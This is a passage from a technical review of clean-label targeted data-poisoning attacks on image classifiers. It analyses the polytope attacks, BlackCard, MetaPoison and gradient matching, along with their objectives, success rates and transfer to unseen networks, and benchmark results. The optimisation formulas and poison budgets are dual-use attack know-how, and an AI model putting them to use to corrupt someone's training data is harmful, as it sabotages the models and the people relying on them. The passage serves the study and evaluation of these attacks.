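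They also tested whether frogs and ships were an unusually easy pair. Across all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with five targets for each, the average success rate was 40.83%, again over all eight victims. The attack was much less successful when the intended label was airplane or deer. This shows that the original result does not depend on a lucky choice of classes, although the test still uses small photographs from one dataset.

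Bullseye Polytope's advantage over Convex Polytope depends on the optimisation step at which one compares them. The paper's 7.44 percentage points for frozen features is an average over the whole optimisation, so it partly reflects Bullseye Polytope's faster progress in the early steps. In the slides, Aghakhani and colleagues give 10 points. After 800 steps, the single-draw version of Bullseye Polytope had a success rate of 42.5%, against 37.25% for Convex Polytope.

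The difference was larger under end-to-end fine-tuning, where Aghakhani and colleagues applied both attacks at several layers and stopped after 1,500 steps. Averaged over eight victims, the three-draw version had a success rate 26.75 points higher than Convex Polytope's, and it took 98 minutes instead of 1,180. The improvement was about 24 points on three of the four black-box victims (MobileNetV2, ResNet18 and DenseNet121), and none of the attacks transferred to the fourth, GoogLeNet. These averages imply an improvement of roughly 18 points on the black-box victims and 35 on the four grey-box ones.

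### More poisons help more than larger perturbations

Aghakhani and colleagues varied the number of poisons while keeping the bound at 0.1 and the fine-tuning set at 500 images. Each class had 50 images, so five poisons were 1% of the dataset but 10% of the ship images.

| Poisons | Share of all fine-tuning images | Share of ship images | Success rate over eight victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | 6% | 28% |
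| 5 | 1% | 10% | 42.5% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 14% | 49.5% |
| 10 | 2% | 20% | 57.75% |
| 25 | 5% | 50% | 75% |

Adding poisons makes them more likely to outnumber the real frogs near the target, which would explain the increase. Aghakhani and colleagues found that attacks failed mainly because some correctly labelled frogs in the fine-tuning set were close enough to the target for the victim to label it a frog. Often the victim labelled a few of the poisons as frogs too. Aghakhani and colleagues also checked the loss and found that the extra poisons generally didn't surround the target better.

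The success rate therefore depends on both the victim's network and images the attacker hasn't seen. For the same reason, a 1% budget in this test is hard to compare with 1% of a large dataset, which may have many more clean images near the target.

With five poisons, raising the perturbation bound from 0.01 to 0.03 increased the success rate from 4.5% to 33%. The rate was about 40% at 0.05 and 42.5% at 0.1, with no clear benefit from larger bounds (39.75% at 0.2 and 43.25% at 0.3). Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that larger perturbations can't help once the real frog images are the obstacle.

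The bound of 0.1 in the main tests is large, more than three times the later benchmark's 8/255. Aghakhani and colleagues concede that their attack adds noticeable noise to the poisons. Zhu and colleagues write that Convex Polytope's poisons are harder to detect, but they are comparing them with feature collision's, in which parts of the target were visible. A person who doesn't see the target in a poison could still notice the noise.

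The bound of 0.03 is close to the benchmark's limit, so the 33% result is a fairer measure of a clean-label attack than the headline figures. That result is also mostly grey-box, and the attacker had 18 surrogates trained on the victim's pretraining data. The benchmark later reported far lower black-box success rates when the attacker had a single network.

### When the surrogates learn from different images

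Zhu and colleagues were the first to test how much Convex Polytope depends on shared pretraining data. They computed poisons using 12 surrogate models trained on the first 2,400 images of each CIFAR-10 class, then attacked victim models that were trained on different ranges of images and still had frozen features.

Zhu and colleagues use "50% overlap" for two situations. In one, the victim trained on as many images as the surrogates and shared half of them. In the other, the victim trained on all 4,800 images per class, including every image the surrogates had used. When the victim and surrogates shared no images, the poisons still worked on some victims, and they transferred better to high-capacity networks such as DPN92 and DenseNet121 than to SENet18 and MobileNetV2. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the attack may remain powerful without access to the victim's training data, as long as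 the victim generalises well.

Aghakhani and colleagues' results are less encouraging for an attacker. They trained all the victims on the first 2,400 images of each class, and trained 18 surrogates on either the other 2,400 or a range that shared half of the victim's images. Every network learned from the same number of images, and only the overlap changed. With no overlap, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope both succeeded only 20–25% of the time, much less often than when half the images were shared. These rates are again averages over six grey-box and two black-box victims.

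When half the images were in common, Bullseye Polytope was about 6 to 9 points better than Convex Polytope, depending on how many dropout draws it used, but it was hardly better when none were. This may be because centring protects against small differences between feature spaces but not large ones. In the one-feature example, a target that moves to −5 is outside both pairs of poisons.

Aghakhani and colleagues describe the test without shared images as much stricter than what researchers usually assume, since the attacker hasn't seen the victim's weights, its pretraining data or, apart from the poisons, its fine-tuning data. But the victim's dataset was only mildly unfamiliar, because the surrogates' images came from the same collection, in the same ten classes and the same proportions. A developer who pretrained on different photographs with different classes could have a feature extractor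 much less like the surrogates, and this test doesn't measure how often the poisons would work on it.

### BlackCard's claim to need no knowledge of the victim

BlackCard uses a single surrogate and no polytope. Guo and Liu write the objective outlined earlier, feature collision with two added terms, as

$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|x - x^b\|^2 + \alpha \Big( \|f_A(x) - 1\|^2 - \|\phi(x) - \phi(x^b)\|^2 + \|\phi(x) - \phi(x^t)\|^2 \Big)$$

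Guo and Liu trained a copy of the surrogate on the mislabelled target, and f_A(x) is that copy's probability for the base-class label. φ is the original surrogate's feature extractor, and α balances the attack against the visible change. The second and third terms are the additions.

The last two terms combine in a way that makes BlackCard more than an improved collision. When they are written out, the squared size of φ(x) cancels:

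$$- \|\phi(x) - \phi(x^b)\|^2 + \|\phi(x) - \phi(x^t)\|^2 = 2\,\phi(x)\cdot\big(\phi(x^b) - \phi(x^t)\big) + \text{constant}$$

The remainder pushes the poison's features in the direction from the base image to the target, and the two terms together don't stop them at the target. With one feature, a base image at −1 and a target at 1, the sum is −4φ(x), which keeps falling as the poison passes 1. Only the terms for visible change and for the copy's confidence limit how far it goes. A poison that overshoots the target on the surrogate might still be near it on a victim that is less sensitive to the same pixel changes, which would help the attack carry over. Guo and Liu's main experiments don't remove the terms one at a time, so they don't show which terms matter.

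Guo and Liu call the attack "knowledge-oblivious", but the attacker needs to know the task and the list of labels, and needs a surrogate that is not much better than the victim. In tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they computed poisons on a surrogate with 98.21% accuracy. A victim with only 83.24% accuracy assigned 6.43% confidence to the attacker's label. On CIFAR-10, with a surrogate at 92.37% accuracy and a victim at 74.38%, the victim's confidence in the attacker's label was 0.15%.

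The attacker can meet this condition by choosing a weak surrogate. The weakest CIFAR-10 surrogate gave at least 98% confidence on all five victims, some of which were much more accurate than the surrogate. Guo and Liu also attacked victims with very different architectures from the surrogate's, pairing a DenseNet with a ResNet on CIFAR-10. If these results hold up in other tests, BlackCard transfers much better than either polytope attack.

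But the main target was a plain black card, which doesn't belong to any class in the training data. A frog target has correctly labelled frogs nearby in feature space, and Aghakhani and colleagues found that such images were the main reason their attack failed. A black card has no such images nearby to counteract the poison. Guo and Liu show successful attacks on a few other targets, including a speed limit sign, but do not report success rates for them.

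BlackCard's results also depend heavily on the number of poisons. A single poison succeeded at least 98% of the time on digits, clothing, traffic signs and two sets of faces, but only 10.4% of the time on CIFAR-10, which is about chance for ten labels. With several poisons, the success rate was 100% on all six tasks. CIFAR-10 is the only dataset also used to test Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope, and there it took six poisons to make the victim model assign full confidence to the wrong label.

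Guo and Liu's main text gives no maximum pixel change, number of trials or training-set size, and it doesn't make clear whether the victims were fine-tuned or trained from scratch. Readers therefore have only the example images to judge how clean the poisons are, and they can't tell whether six poisons are a large or tiny share of the training data.

The attacker may also know more about the training data than the setup assumes. For every task except handwritten digits, Guo and Liu's listed surrogates are public models for the same dataset, so the surrogate and the victim probably learned from many of the same images. Aghakhani and colleagues' tests suggest that this overlap could raise the success rate considerably. Guo and Liu did not run a comparison in which the two shared no training images.

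## How far do optimised poisons carry over when the victim trains from scratch?

Feature collision and the polytope attacks position the poisons in a feature space that already exists when the victim starts training. A victim that trains from scratch has no such space. The feature vectors of all images, including the target and the poisons, keep changing until training ends, so the attacker has no reason to expect the victim's features to preserve a polytope computed on a pretrained network.

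When the victim trains from scratch, the poisons help form its features. Training on 500 altered dog images can teach the network to separate them from the bird image they matched on the surrogate, much as it can under end-to-end fine-tuning. An attack on such a victim has to influence the training itself.

### MetaPoison simulates a little of the training

With MetaPoison, Huang and colleagues return to the nested optimisation but cut the inner part short. The attacker takes a partly trained surrogate with weights θ_0, simulates two training steps on data that include the poisons, and then adjusts the poisons:

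$$\theta_{j+1} = \theta_j - \alpha \, G(\theta_j, X_p) \qquad \text{for } j = 0, 1$$

$$X_p \leftarrow X_p - \eta \, \nabla_{X_p} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

X_p is the set of poisons, and α and η are the step sizes for the weights and the pixels, respectively. G is the gradient of the ordinary training loss on the clean images and the poisons together. 𝓛_adv measures how far the surrogate is from giving the target the attacker's label. θ_2 depends on the poisons' pixels through both training steps, so the attacker can differentiate through those steps to find how to change each pixel to lower 𝓛_adv. The attacker then cuts back any change that exceeds the bound and repeats the procedure, 60 times in most of the tests.

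Two training steps are a tiny part of a training run and usually don't change the target's label. In one test, with frogs as poisons and an airplane as the target, the surrogates' average 𝓛_adv fell from about 9 to about 4, and the label changes only below 0. The poisons still worked on victims because they push the victim slightly in the same direction again and again over 200 epochs (passes over the training data). The surrogates' loss was also a poor guide to the final result, because it levelled off after about 25 updates while the poisons kept becoming more effective against victims for up to 200 updates.

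Poisons optimised on a single surrogate overfit to it, so Huang and colleagues average 𝓛_adv over 24 surrogates, each at a different stage of training. Between updates to the poisons, every surrogate trains on clean data for one more epoch, and any that reaches the end of its schedule restarts from new random weights. These restarts raised the success rate from 51% to 60%. The gain from adding surrogates levelled off at about 24. One simulated training step worked less well than two, but anything from two to nine gave similar results.

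All 24 surrogates have the same architecture, so averaging over them accounts for the attacker's uncertainty about the victim's weights and stage of training, but not about its architecture.

Huang and colleagues also plotted the features of one successfully poisoned victim, layer by layer. In the early layers, the poisoned dogs lay among the birds. They moved to the dogs' side only in the last layer, and the target bird moved with them. Feature collision is designed to produce this outcome, but here it came from the victim's own training.

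### MetaPoison on other architectures and training settings

The main tests used CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons among 50,000 training images, with pixel changes bounded by 8/255 plus a small colour shift. The victims were three convolutional networks: VGG13, ResNet20 and the six-layer ConvNetBN. For each pair of classes, Huang and colleagues attacked ten targets and trained six victims per target. In grey-box tests, where the surrogates had the same architecture as the victim, between 40% and 90% of attacks succeeded, depending on the architecture and the classes. The rate was 72% for ResNet20 with birds as targets and dogs as poisons.

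Poisons computed on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other two architectures, surprisingly close to their success rate on ResNet20 itself. Poisons computed on VGG13 worked much less well on ResNet20. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because VGG13 lacks batch normalisation, a rescaling of each layer's outputs that may keep poisons from overfitting to the surrogate. They did not test this by adding batch normalisation to VGG13.

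In a separate test, they kept the architecture fixed and changed how the victim trained. They computed poisons on ConvNetBN with one learning rate, one batch size and no regularisation, then trained 30 victims for each of ten birds under various other settings. Data augmentation and large changes in learning rate or batch size lowered the success rate, but not substantially.

Of these experiments, only the trial on Google's Cloud AutoML service changed both the architecture and the training recipe. The default recipe also makes the attack easier, because it includes neither augmentation nor weight decay, a penalty on large weights. ResNet20 victims trained this way reached only about 80% accuracy on clean images. Geiping and colleagues, who included several members of the MetaPoison team, later tested MetaPoison on ResNet-18 victims that were trained with a more realistic recipe and reached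 about 92% accuracy. The attack succeeded 42.5% of the time, even though the surrogates had the same architecture as the victims. Those tests used a different network and different targets, so the recipe may not explain the whole difference, but the 70% black-box success rate would probably be lower against a more carefully trained victim.

The attack's success also depends on chance in the victim's training. Huang and colleagues computed six sets of poisons for the same bird, changing only the random seed, and trained 300 victims on each set. The six sets were almost equally effective, each succeeding on roughly half its victims. Whether the attack worked on a particular victim depended on that victim's random initialisation and image order, which the attacker could not control.

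MetaPoison also requires a lot of computation. Geiping and colleagues count three training passes for each surrogate and update, two for the simulation and one to advance the surrogate, and double this to allow for differentiating through them. With 60 updates and 24 surrogates, that makes 3 × 2 × 60 × 24 = 8,640 epochs, or about 8,900 with the surrogates' initial training. For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues put the time at about six GPU-hours, which many attackers could manage. For ImageNet, which has more than a million larger photographs, Geiping and colleagues estimate over 500 GPU-days.

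### Gradient matching replaces the simulation with an angle

Most of that computation goes into simulating training steps whose effect the attacker can approximate. The gradient of a loss lists how quickly the loss would rise as each weight increases, and a training step moves the weights in the opposite direction. If g_p is the gradient of the training loss on the poisons and g_t is the gradient of the attacker's loss on the target, a step of size α on the poisons changes the attacker's loss by roughly −α g_t·g_p. The attacker's loss therefore falls when the two gradients point in similar directions.

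*Witches' Brew* builds its attack on this. An attacker who could add the frog photograph to the training set with the label "ship" would succeed easily, because its gradient would move the weights the right way. The clean-label rule forbids that, but the attacker can alter real ships until their combined gradient resembles the one the mislabelled frog would have produced. With

$$g_t = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t, \theta), y^{\text{adv}}\big), \qquad g_p = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i, \theta), y_i\big)$$

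the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta, \theta) = 1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\|g_t\| \, \|g_p\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Geiping and colleagues match the direction and ignore the length because gradients vary so much in size over a training run that no set of poisons could match both direction and length throughout. In their tests on ResNet-18, the cosine objective succeeded 91.25% of the time, against 61.25% for an objective that also penalised differences in length. On very thin versions of the network, the objective that penalised length did better.

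Suppose a network has only two weights, the target's gradient is (3, 4) and the poisons' average gradient is (4, 3). Both gradients have length 5, so their cosine is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96. A step of size 0.01 on the poisons lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.01 × 24 = 0.24. On another network, the same altered images might have the gradient (4, −3). Even if the target's gradient were still (3, 4), the cosine would be (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. The same step would move the second network's weights just as far but would not lower the attacker's loss.

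### What the descent proposition assumes about the victim

Geiping and colleagues give a condition under which ordinary training lowers the attacker's loss without the victim knowing. Let θ_k be the victim's weights at step k, α_k the step size and γ_k the angle between the target's gradient and the gradient of the whole training loss. Let L be a constant that limits how quickly the gradient of the attacker's loss can change. The attacker's loss falls at step k if, for some fixed β below 1,

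$$\alpha_k L < \beta \cos(\gamma_k) \, \frac{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)\|}{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_k)\|}$$

The paper's main text inverts the ratio of the two lengths, but the proof in its appendix supports the version given here. In the two-weight example, if the victim trained only on the poisons, the lengths would cancel and the condition would hold for any L below 96. If the cosine were 0, the condition could never hold.

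According to the second half of the proposition, if the cosine eventually stays above some fixed positive number, the gradient of the attacker's loss shrinks towards zero, even though the victim never computes that loss. The victim may still not give the target the attacker's label, because the loss can stop falling while it is still high. The proposition also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the victims in the experiments used small random batches and momentum.

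The strongest assumption behind Geiping and colleagues' attack, as they acknowledge, is that the gradients stay aligned throughout the victim's training. The attacker aligns them at the weights of one trained surrogate, but the victim passes through thousands of other sets of weights, and if its architecture is different, it can never reach the surrogate's. Geiping and colleagues tracked the average alignment in a ResNet-18 victim and found that it stayed positive throughout training, while in an unpoisoned ResNet-18 it turned negative after the first phase. That supports the assumption for one architecture. They show no similar measurement for a victim whose architecture differed from the surrogate's, which would be the most informative case for black-box attacks.

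The clean images also matter, because the condition involves the gradient of all the training data and the attacker controls only the poisons' part. If 1% of the images are poisons with an average gradient of (4, 3), they contribute 0.01 × 24 = 0.24 to the product with the target's gradient. An average clean gradient of just (−0.04, −0.04) would contribute about −0.28, and the attacker's loss would rise even though the poisons are well aligned.

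*Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023) takes another approach to the victim's unknown weights by searching for poisons that still work on the least favourable model with weights close to the surrogate's. Every model in that search has the surrogate's architecture, so the method doesn't explicitly optimise the poisons for a different architecture.

### Augmentation, restarts and ensembles

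Gradient matching needs only one trained surrogate, and the attacker has to process only the poisons and the target, not the whole training set. Geiping and colleagues use some of the time this saves to make the poisons more robust.

The most important addition is augmentation. The victim's random crops and flips can destroy the perturbation, so the attacker applies similar changes to the poisons at every update and differentiates through them. Without this step, the attack on ResNet-18 succeeded every time against victims that did not augment their images but only 32.5% of the time against victims that did. With it, success against augmenting victims rose to 91.25%. Geiping and colleagues conclude that augmentation can replace an ensemble of eight surrogates, which reached 78.75%. However, the table lists the ensemble's victims as not augmenting, so the comparison is uncertain.

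The attacker also repeats the optimisation from eight random starting perturbations and keeps the poisons with the lowest 𝓑. Each run takes 250 updates, and stopping after 50 lowered the success rate to 40%. Adding more surrogates gave a modest but steady improvement on CIFAR-10, but Geiping and colleagues didn't add them on ImageNet, where each one takes much longer to train.

### Most of the headline rates are grey-box

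For each CIFAR-10 experiment, Geiping and colleagues drew ten random combinations of target, label and base images and trained eight new victim models on each poisoned dataset. They also tested the feature-collision and Bullseye Polytope objectives in the same procedure, changing only the objective. They ran MetaPoison with its own code. For every result in the table, the poisons were crafted on the same architecture as the victim, and 1% of the training images were altered.

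| Attack | Six-layer ConvNet, bound 32/255 (grey-box) | ResNet-18, bound 16/255 (grey-box) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope objective | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature-collision objective | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35% (bound 16/255) | 42.5% |

The ResNet-18 column supports the argument that collisions lose their meaning when the victim trains from scratch, but the ConvNet column shows a limit to it. In a shallow network, with a bound four times the benchmark's 8/255, poisons that surround the target on a surrogate still work on most newly trained victims. Shallow networks that start from different weights may end up with similar features, or such large perturbations may carry visible traces of the target that any network would pick up. The experiment changed the depth and the bound together, so it can't separate the two explanations. The results may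 also understate how well MetaPoison works, since its designers tuned it for a bound of 8/255 with a colour shift.

On ImageNet, the surrogates were public networks pretrained on the clean version of the victim's training set. The attack took less than four GPU-hours.

| ImageNet test | Victims | Success rate | Attacker's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 0.05% poisons, bound 8/255 | 10 | 80% | Grey-box |
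| Victim trains on a random half of the data | 5 | 100% | Grey-box |
| Victim trains on a random 30% | 5 | 60% | Grey-box |
| Surrogate and victim each train on their own random half | 5 | 80% | Grey-box |
| Surrogate and victim each train on their own random 30% | 5 | 60% | Grey-box |
| Surrogate has a different architecture, 0.1% poisons, bound 16/255 | 10 per pair | No figures in the text | Black-box |

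The black-box row matters most here but is the least precise. Geiping and colleagues chart the results for pairs of common architectures and conclude that poisons can carry over between them, but they do not state the rates. On the common benchmark, the same attack's success rate fell from 45% on the surrogate's own architecture to 8% on VGG11.

The reduced-data tests are more encouraging for an attacker who doesn't know exactly which images the victim will use. But with five victims, each success adds 20 percentage points to the success rate. Two random halves of one dataset also share about half their images, so these tests are much less demanding than the polytope tests in which the surrogates and victims had no pretraining images in common.

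The ImageNet budgets are also large relative to a single class. As Huang and colleagues point out, each class in a dataset with 1,000 equal classes makes up 0.1% of the images. An attacker who alters 0.05% of ImageNet, all in one class, therefore changes about half the images in that class, and one who alters 0.1% changes almost all of them. On CIFAR-10, a 1% budget covers a tenth of the base class.

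### A cheaper attack with high black-box rates

The highest black-box rates for victims trained from scratch come from Zheng and Li, in *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning*. Their attack starts from the small change in the surrogate's weights that would bring the target closer to the attacker's label, δ = −α g_t. It then compares how the training loss on the poisons responds to their pixels before and after that change, and moves the pixels in the direction

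$$-\left( \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(\theta + \delta)}{\partial X_p} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(\theta)}{\partial X_p} \right)$$

The network fits the resulting images better once it has moved towards misclassifying the target, so training on them encourages that move. Zheng and Li show that for small δ, the direction approximates the one that would most increase g_t·g_p. The attack's objective is therefore nearly the same as that of gradient matching, except that it also depends on the lengths of the gradients. The attack needs only ordinary gradients, and each update took about half as long as MetaPoison's on VGG13 and ResNet20.

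They tested the attack on the same three architectures as Huang and colleagues, with eight surrogates of a single architecture and 500 poisons among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. 97.8% of attacks succeeded when the surrogates had the victim's architecture, compared with about 80% when they didn't. Success rates ranged from 73.3% to 93.3% across the six mismatched pairs of surrogate and victim architectures.

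These figures come from three target images, all of birds, with ten victims retrained for each. They show how much the victim's random start matters for those targets, but not whether the results hold for others. Zheng and Li do not say whether the victims trained on augmented images. The poisons are also altered more than a bound of 8/255 or 16/255 suggests, because Zheng and Li first blend in a 10% copy of the target, which can change a pixel by up to 25/255. They consider MetaPoison's colour shift too visible, noting that it turned one dog green, and use a shift half as large.

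The results also don't settle which architecture makes the best surrogate. In the text, ResNet20 has the highest rate at 88.3%, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding, followed by ConvNetBN at 80% and VGG13 at 75%. But the table doesn't label which axis is the surrogate, and neither way of reading it matches all three rates.

They also report 96.7% success across all three victims with poisons crafted on ConvNetBN, but this result is not comparable with the others because the poisons came from the target's own class and any wrong label counted as a success.

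### Averages hide large differences between targets

Targets vary in how hard they are to attack, so three or ten are too few. Huang and colleagues found that the success rate depended more on the target image than on the pair of classes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured the variation on a much larger scale. They used gradient matching to try to get each of 100 CIFAR-10 airplane images misclassified as each of the other nine classes, and trained eight ResNet-18 victims from scratch for every combination. They call the attack white-box, but it is grey-box by this report's definition because each victim started from new random weights.

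The average success rate was 78.94%. In 58.67% of the 900 combinations, all eight attacks succeeded, while in 17.44% fewer than 40% did. Xu and colleagues could partly predict which targets would be hard to poison. They trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often each one classified a test image correctly during training. The attack's success rate was 47.28% for the 50 airplanes that the clean networks classified correctly most often and 93.83% for the 50 they classified correctly least often. The gap was wider for VGG-13, where the rate was 9.4% or 21.9% (depending on the attacker's label) for the first group and 100% for the second. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, where one group of targets predicted to be easy to poison was the hardest.

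An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the rate at which unpoisoned models make the same mistake. Some of the easy targets were ones that clean networks already tended to misclassify. Clean networks classified one car correctly only 2.75% of the time, and the attack on it succeeded 98.61% of the time. In Xu and colleagues' wider experiment, the clean model already gave the target the attacker's label in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of target and label, and they excluded those combinations from their comparison of labels.

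The variation between targets on one known architecture is thus as large as most of the reported differences between grey-box and black-box attacks. Zheng and Li's drop from 97.8% to about 80% could be quite different with three other birds as targets, and comparing rates across papers that chose different targets is even less reliable.

### Do the poisons reach transformers?

All the victims so far in this section whose architectures are known are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Many current vision systems use transformers, which split the image into patches and combine information from all of them. The best evidence on whether gradient matching carries over to transformers comes from research on tracing the use of datasets.

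*Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) uses optimised poisons to let the owner of a dataset check whether someone else has trained a model on it. The targets, called keys, are images of random noise with randomly chosen labels. The owner alters 0.1% of the dataset, within a bound of 16/255, so that models trained on it tend to give the keys those labels. The tests used ImageNet, with vision transformers and ResNets of various sizes, all trained with modern recipes. They also varied the architecture and augmentation between the owner's surrogate and the suspected model. Detection still worked, but with less confidence than when the two matched.

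This is evidence of carry-over under conditions closer to current practice than the CIFAR-10 tests, but detecting that a model trained on altered data is much easier than controlling its answer. A key can count as a hit if its label appears anywhere among the model's ten most likely classes out of 1,000, which happens 1% of the time by chance. With ten keys, a model that never saw the altered data would have about a 0.0001 probability of three hits. Three hits would therefore be strong evidence that a model had trained on the data, even if it never ranked a key's label first and missed the other seven keys. The owner can also choose convenient targets. Bouaziz and colleagues generated 20 keys and kept the ten with the best alignment. A noise-image key, like BlackCard's black card, also has no correctly labelled neighbours in the training data to counteract the poisons.

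In *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2025), the same team applied the method to audio. They altered 1% of the recordings in two datasets and reliably detected audio transformers trained on them. "Black-box" in the title refers to how the owner queries the finished model. The poisoning itself is grey-box, because the surrogate and the suspected model had the same architecture. The paper doesn't specify whether the suspected models trained from scratch or started from pretrained weights.

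## What did the common benchmark find?

The success rates so far come from experiments that differ in networks, perturbation bounds, targets and training recipes, often all at once. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested six attacks under the same conditions. Four aim at a single unmodified target: feature collision, Convex Polytope, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching (listed as Witches' Brew). The other two are backdoors. Tom Goldstein, one of the researchers, also co-wrote the papers that introduced feature collision, Convex Polytope and gradient matching, so the benchmark isn't the work of hostile outsiders.

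### The same conditions for every attack

In each trial, a fixed random seed determines the target, the base class and the base images, which are the same for every attack. Attacks may change each pixel by at most 8/255. Most of the published scores are averages over 100 trials.

In the fine-tuning tests, the victim keeps a pretrained feature extractor frozen and trains a linear layer on classes that the extractor was not trained on. For the CIFAR-10 version, Schwarzschild and colleagues pretrained all the networks on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs in 100 other classes. The victim then fine-tunes on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 250 from each class, and the attacker may alter 25 of them.

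The attacker has the weights of one ResNet-18. In the white-box test, the victim uses the same network. In the black-box test, the score is the average over two victims, a VGG11 and a MobileNetV2. All the networks were trained with SGD on normalised images with random crops and flips, a setup closer to ordinary practice than the recipes in the original attack papers.

The second version uses TinyImageNet. The networks are pretrained on 100 of its classes, and the victim fine-tunes on the other 100. The attacker has a VGG16 and can alter 250 images, and the unseen victims are a ResNet-34 and a MobileNetV2. TinyImageNet has 500 training images per class, so those 250 images make up 0.5% of the fine-tuning set but half of the base class, compared with a tenth of the base class in the CIFAR-10 version.

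To judge whether such budgets are realistic, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class name and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 images (for "frog") and 14 (for "dog"). They conclude that 25 images out of 250 is already a large budget, and by that standard half a class is extremely large.

### White-box and black-box rates

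| Attack | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | TinyImageNet, white-box | TinyImageNet, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22.0% | 7.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% |
| Convex Polytope | 33.0% | 7.0% | 14.0% | 1.0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85.0% | 8.5% | 100.0% | 10.5% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5.0% | 6.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10.0% | 9.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

Bullseye Polytope's success rate drops the most between known and unseen networks, from 85.0% to 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 100.0% to 10.5% on TinyImageNet. Against the known CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded more than twice as often as Convex Polytope, so placing the target in the middle of the poisons clearly helps there. Against the unseen CIFAR-10 networks, the two attacks differed by 1.5 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of either score. With a single surrogate, the attacker's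 estimate of the victim's feature space may be too inaccurate for centring the target to help. On TinyImageNet, though, Bullseye Polytope was the only attack in the paper's table with a success rate appreciably above 2% on unseen networks.

The CIFAR-10 black-box rates are close to those expected without any attack. MobileNetV2 and VGG11 models fine-tuned on clean data had accuracies of 79.53% and 74.95%, so on average they misclassified about 23% of test images. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, a random target would get the attacker's label by chance about 2.5% of the time. The poisons would then account for only four or five percentage points of a 7% black-box rate. The TinyImageNet test used 100 classes, so chance matches can't average much more than 1%. Bullseye Polytope's 10.5% on TinyImageNet is therefore better evidence that the attack at least partly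 transfers to unknown models than its 8.5% on CIFAR-10.

Some of these numbers are also uncertain because the paper's tables disagree. An appendix table of "complete" CIFAR-10 results lists feature collision at 16.0% white-box and 3.5% black-box, compared with 22.0% and 7.0% in the main table. It lists Convex Polytope at 24.0% and 4.5% instead of 33.0% and 7.0%, and its backdoor scores are lower too. Only Bullseye Polytope's scores match. Another appendix table, on the size of the fine-tuning set, repeats the higher white-box figures, so the lower ones may be left over from an earlier run. Black-box rates are low in both sets, but at 3.5%, feature collision would be hardly better than no attack.

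The discrepancy is larger on the public leaderboard that Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues maintain. It lists feature collision's black-box success rate on TinyImageNet as 32.0%, while both tables in the paper give 2.0%. At 32.0%, feature collision would be by far the best black-box attack on that dataset. The paper gives the result an error bar of 5 points, which it uses only when there are fewer than five successes or failures in 100 trials. A 32.0% rate wouldn't meet that condition, so the leaderboard's figure is probably a typo, unless it comes from a later rerun.

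### The from-scratch average combines two kinds of test

For victims that train from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attacker may alter 500 of the 50,000 images. Gradient matching had an average success rate of 26% across three victims, ten times that of any other attack on the benchmark.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 45% | 25% | 8% | 26.0% |
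| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 0% | 4% | 1% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3% | 3% | 1% | 2.3% |
| Feature collision | 0% | 1% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 0% | 1% | 2% | 1.0% |
| Convex Polytope | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0.7% |

For CIFAR-10, the benchmark's rules give the attacker only a ResNet-18. The 45% is a grey-box rate, because the victim shares the surrogate's architecture but starts from new random weights. The other two victims are black-box, with an average of 16.5%. The 26% averages all three victims, so it overstates the black-box rate by more than half and understates the grey-box rate by 19 points.

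Even 45% is half of the 90% that Geiping and colleagues reported for gradient matching on ResNet-18 with the same 1% of poisons. They allowed changes of up to 16/255, twice the benchmark's bound. The difference can't be due to ignorance of the architecture, though the bound may not fully explain it.

The from-scratch test on TinyImageNet has no black-box victim. The attacker uses a VGG16 and the victim trains another VGG16 (the leaderboard calls it a VGG11), with 250 poisons in the full training set. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time and gradient matching 32%. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran only 25 trials, so each rate has a standard error of more than nine points and the results don't reliably show which attack is better. Bullseye Polytope's 44% is still surprising after its 2.3% on CIFAR-10. Some of the difference may arise because the poisons make up a larger share of the base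 class on TinyImageNet.

### Changing one condition at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues also rebuilt the original tests of the older attacks, then changed one part of the set-up at a time. The feature-collision baseline is the fifty-poison attack on an AlexNet in which every layer is updated. In the Convex Polytope baseline, the attacker alters 5 of 500 fine-tuning images, within a perturbation bound of 25.5/255, and computes the poisons on the victim's own frozen ResNet-18. Both baselines are white-box.

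| Change to the baseline | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Normalised and augmented pretraining images | 42% | 37% |
| The same, with SGD instead of the Adam optimiser | 51% | 12% |
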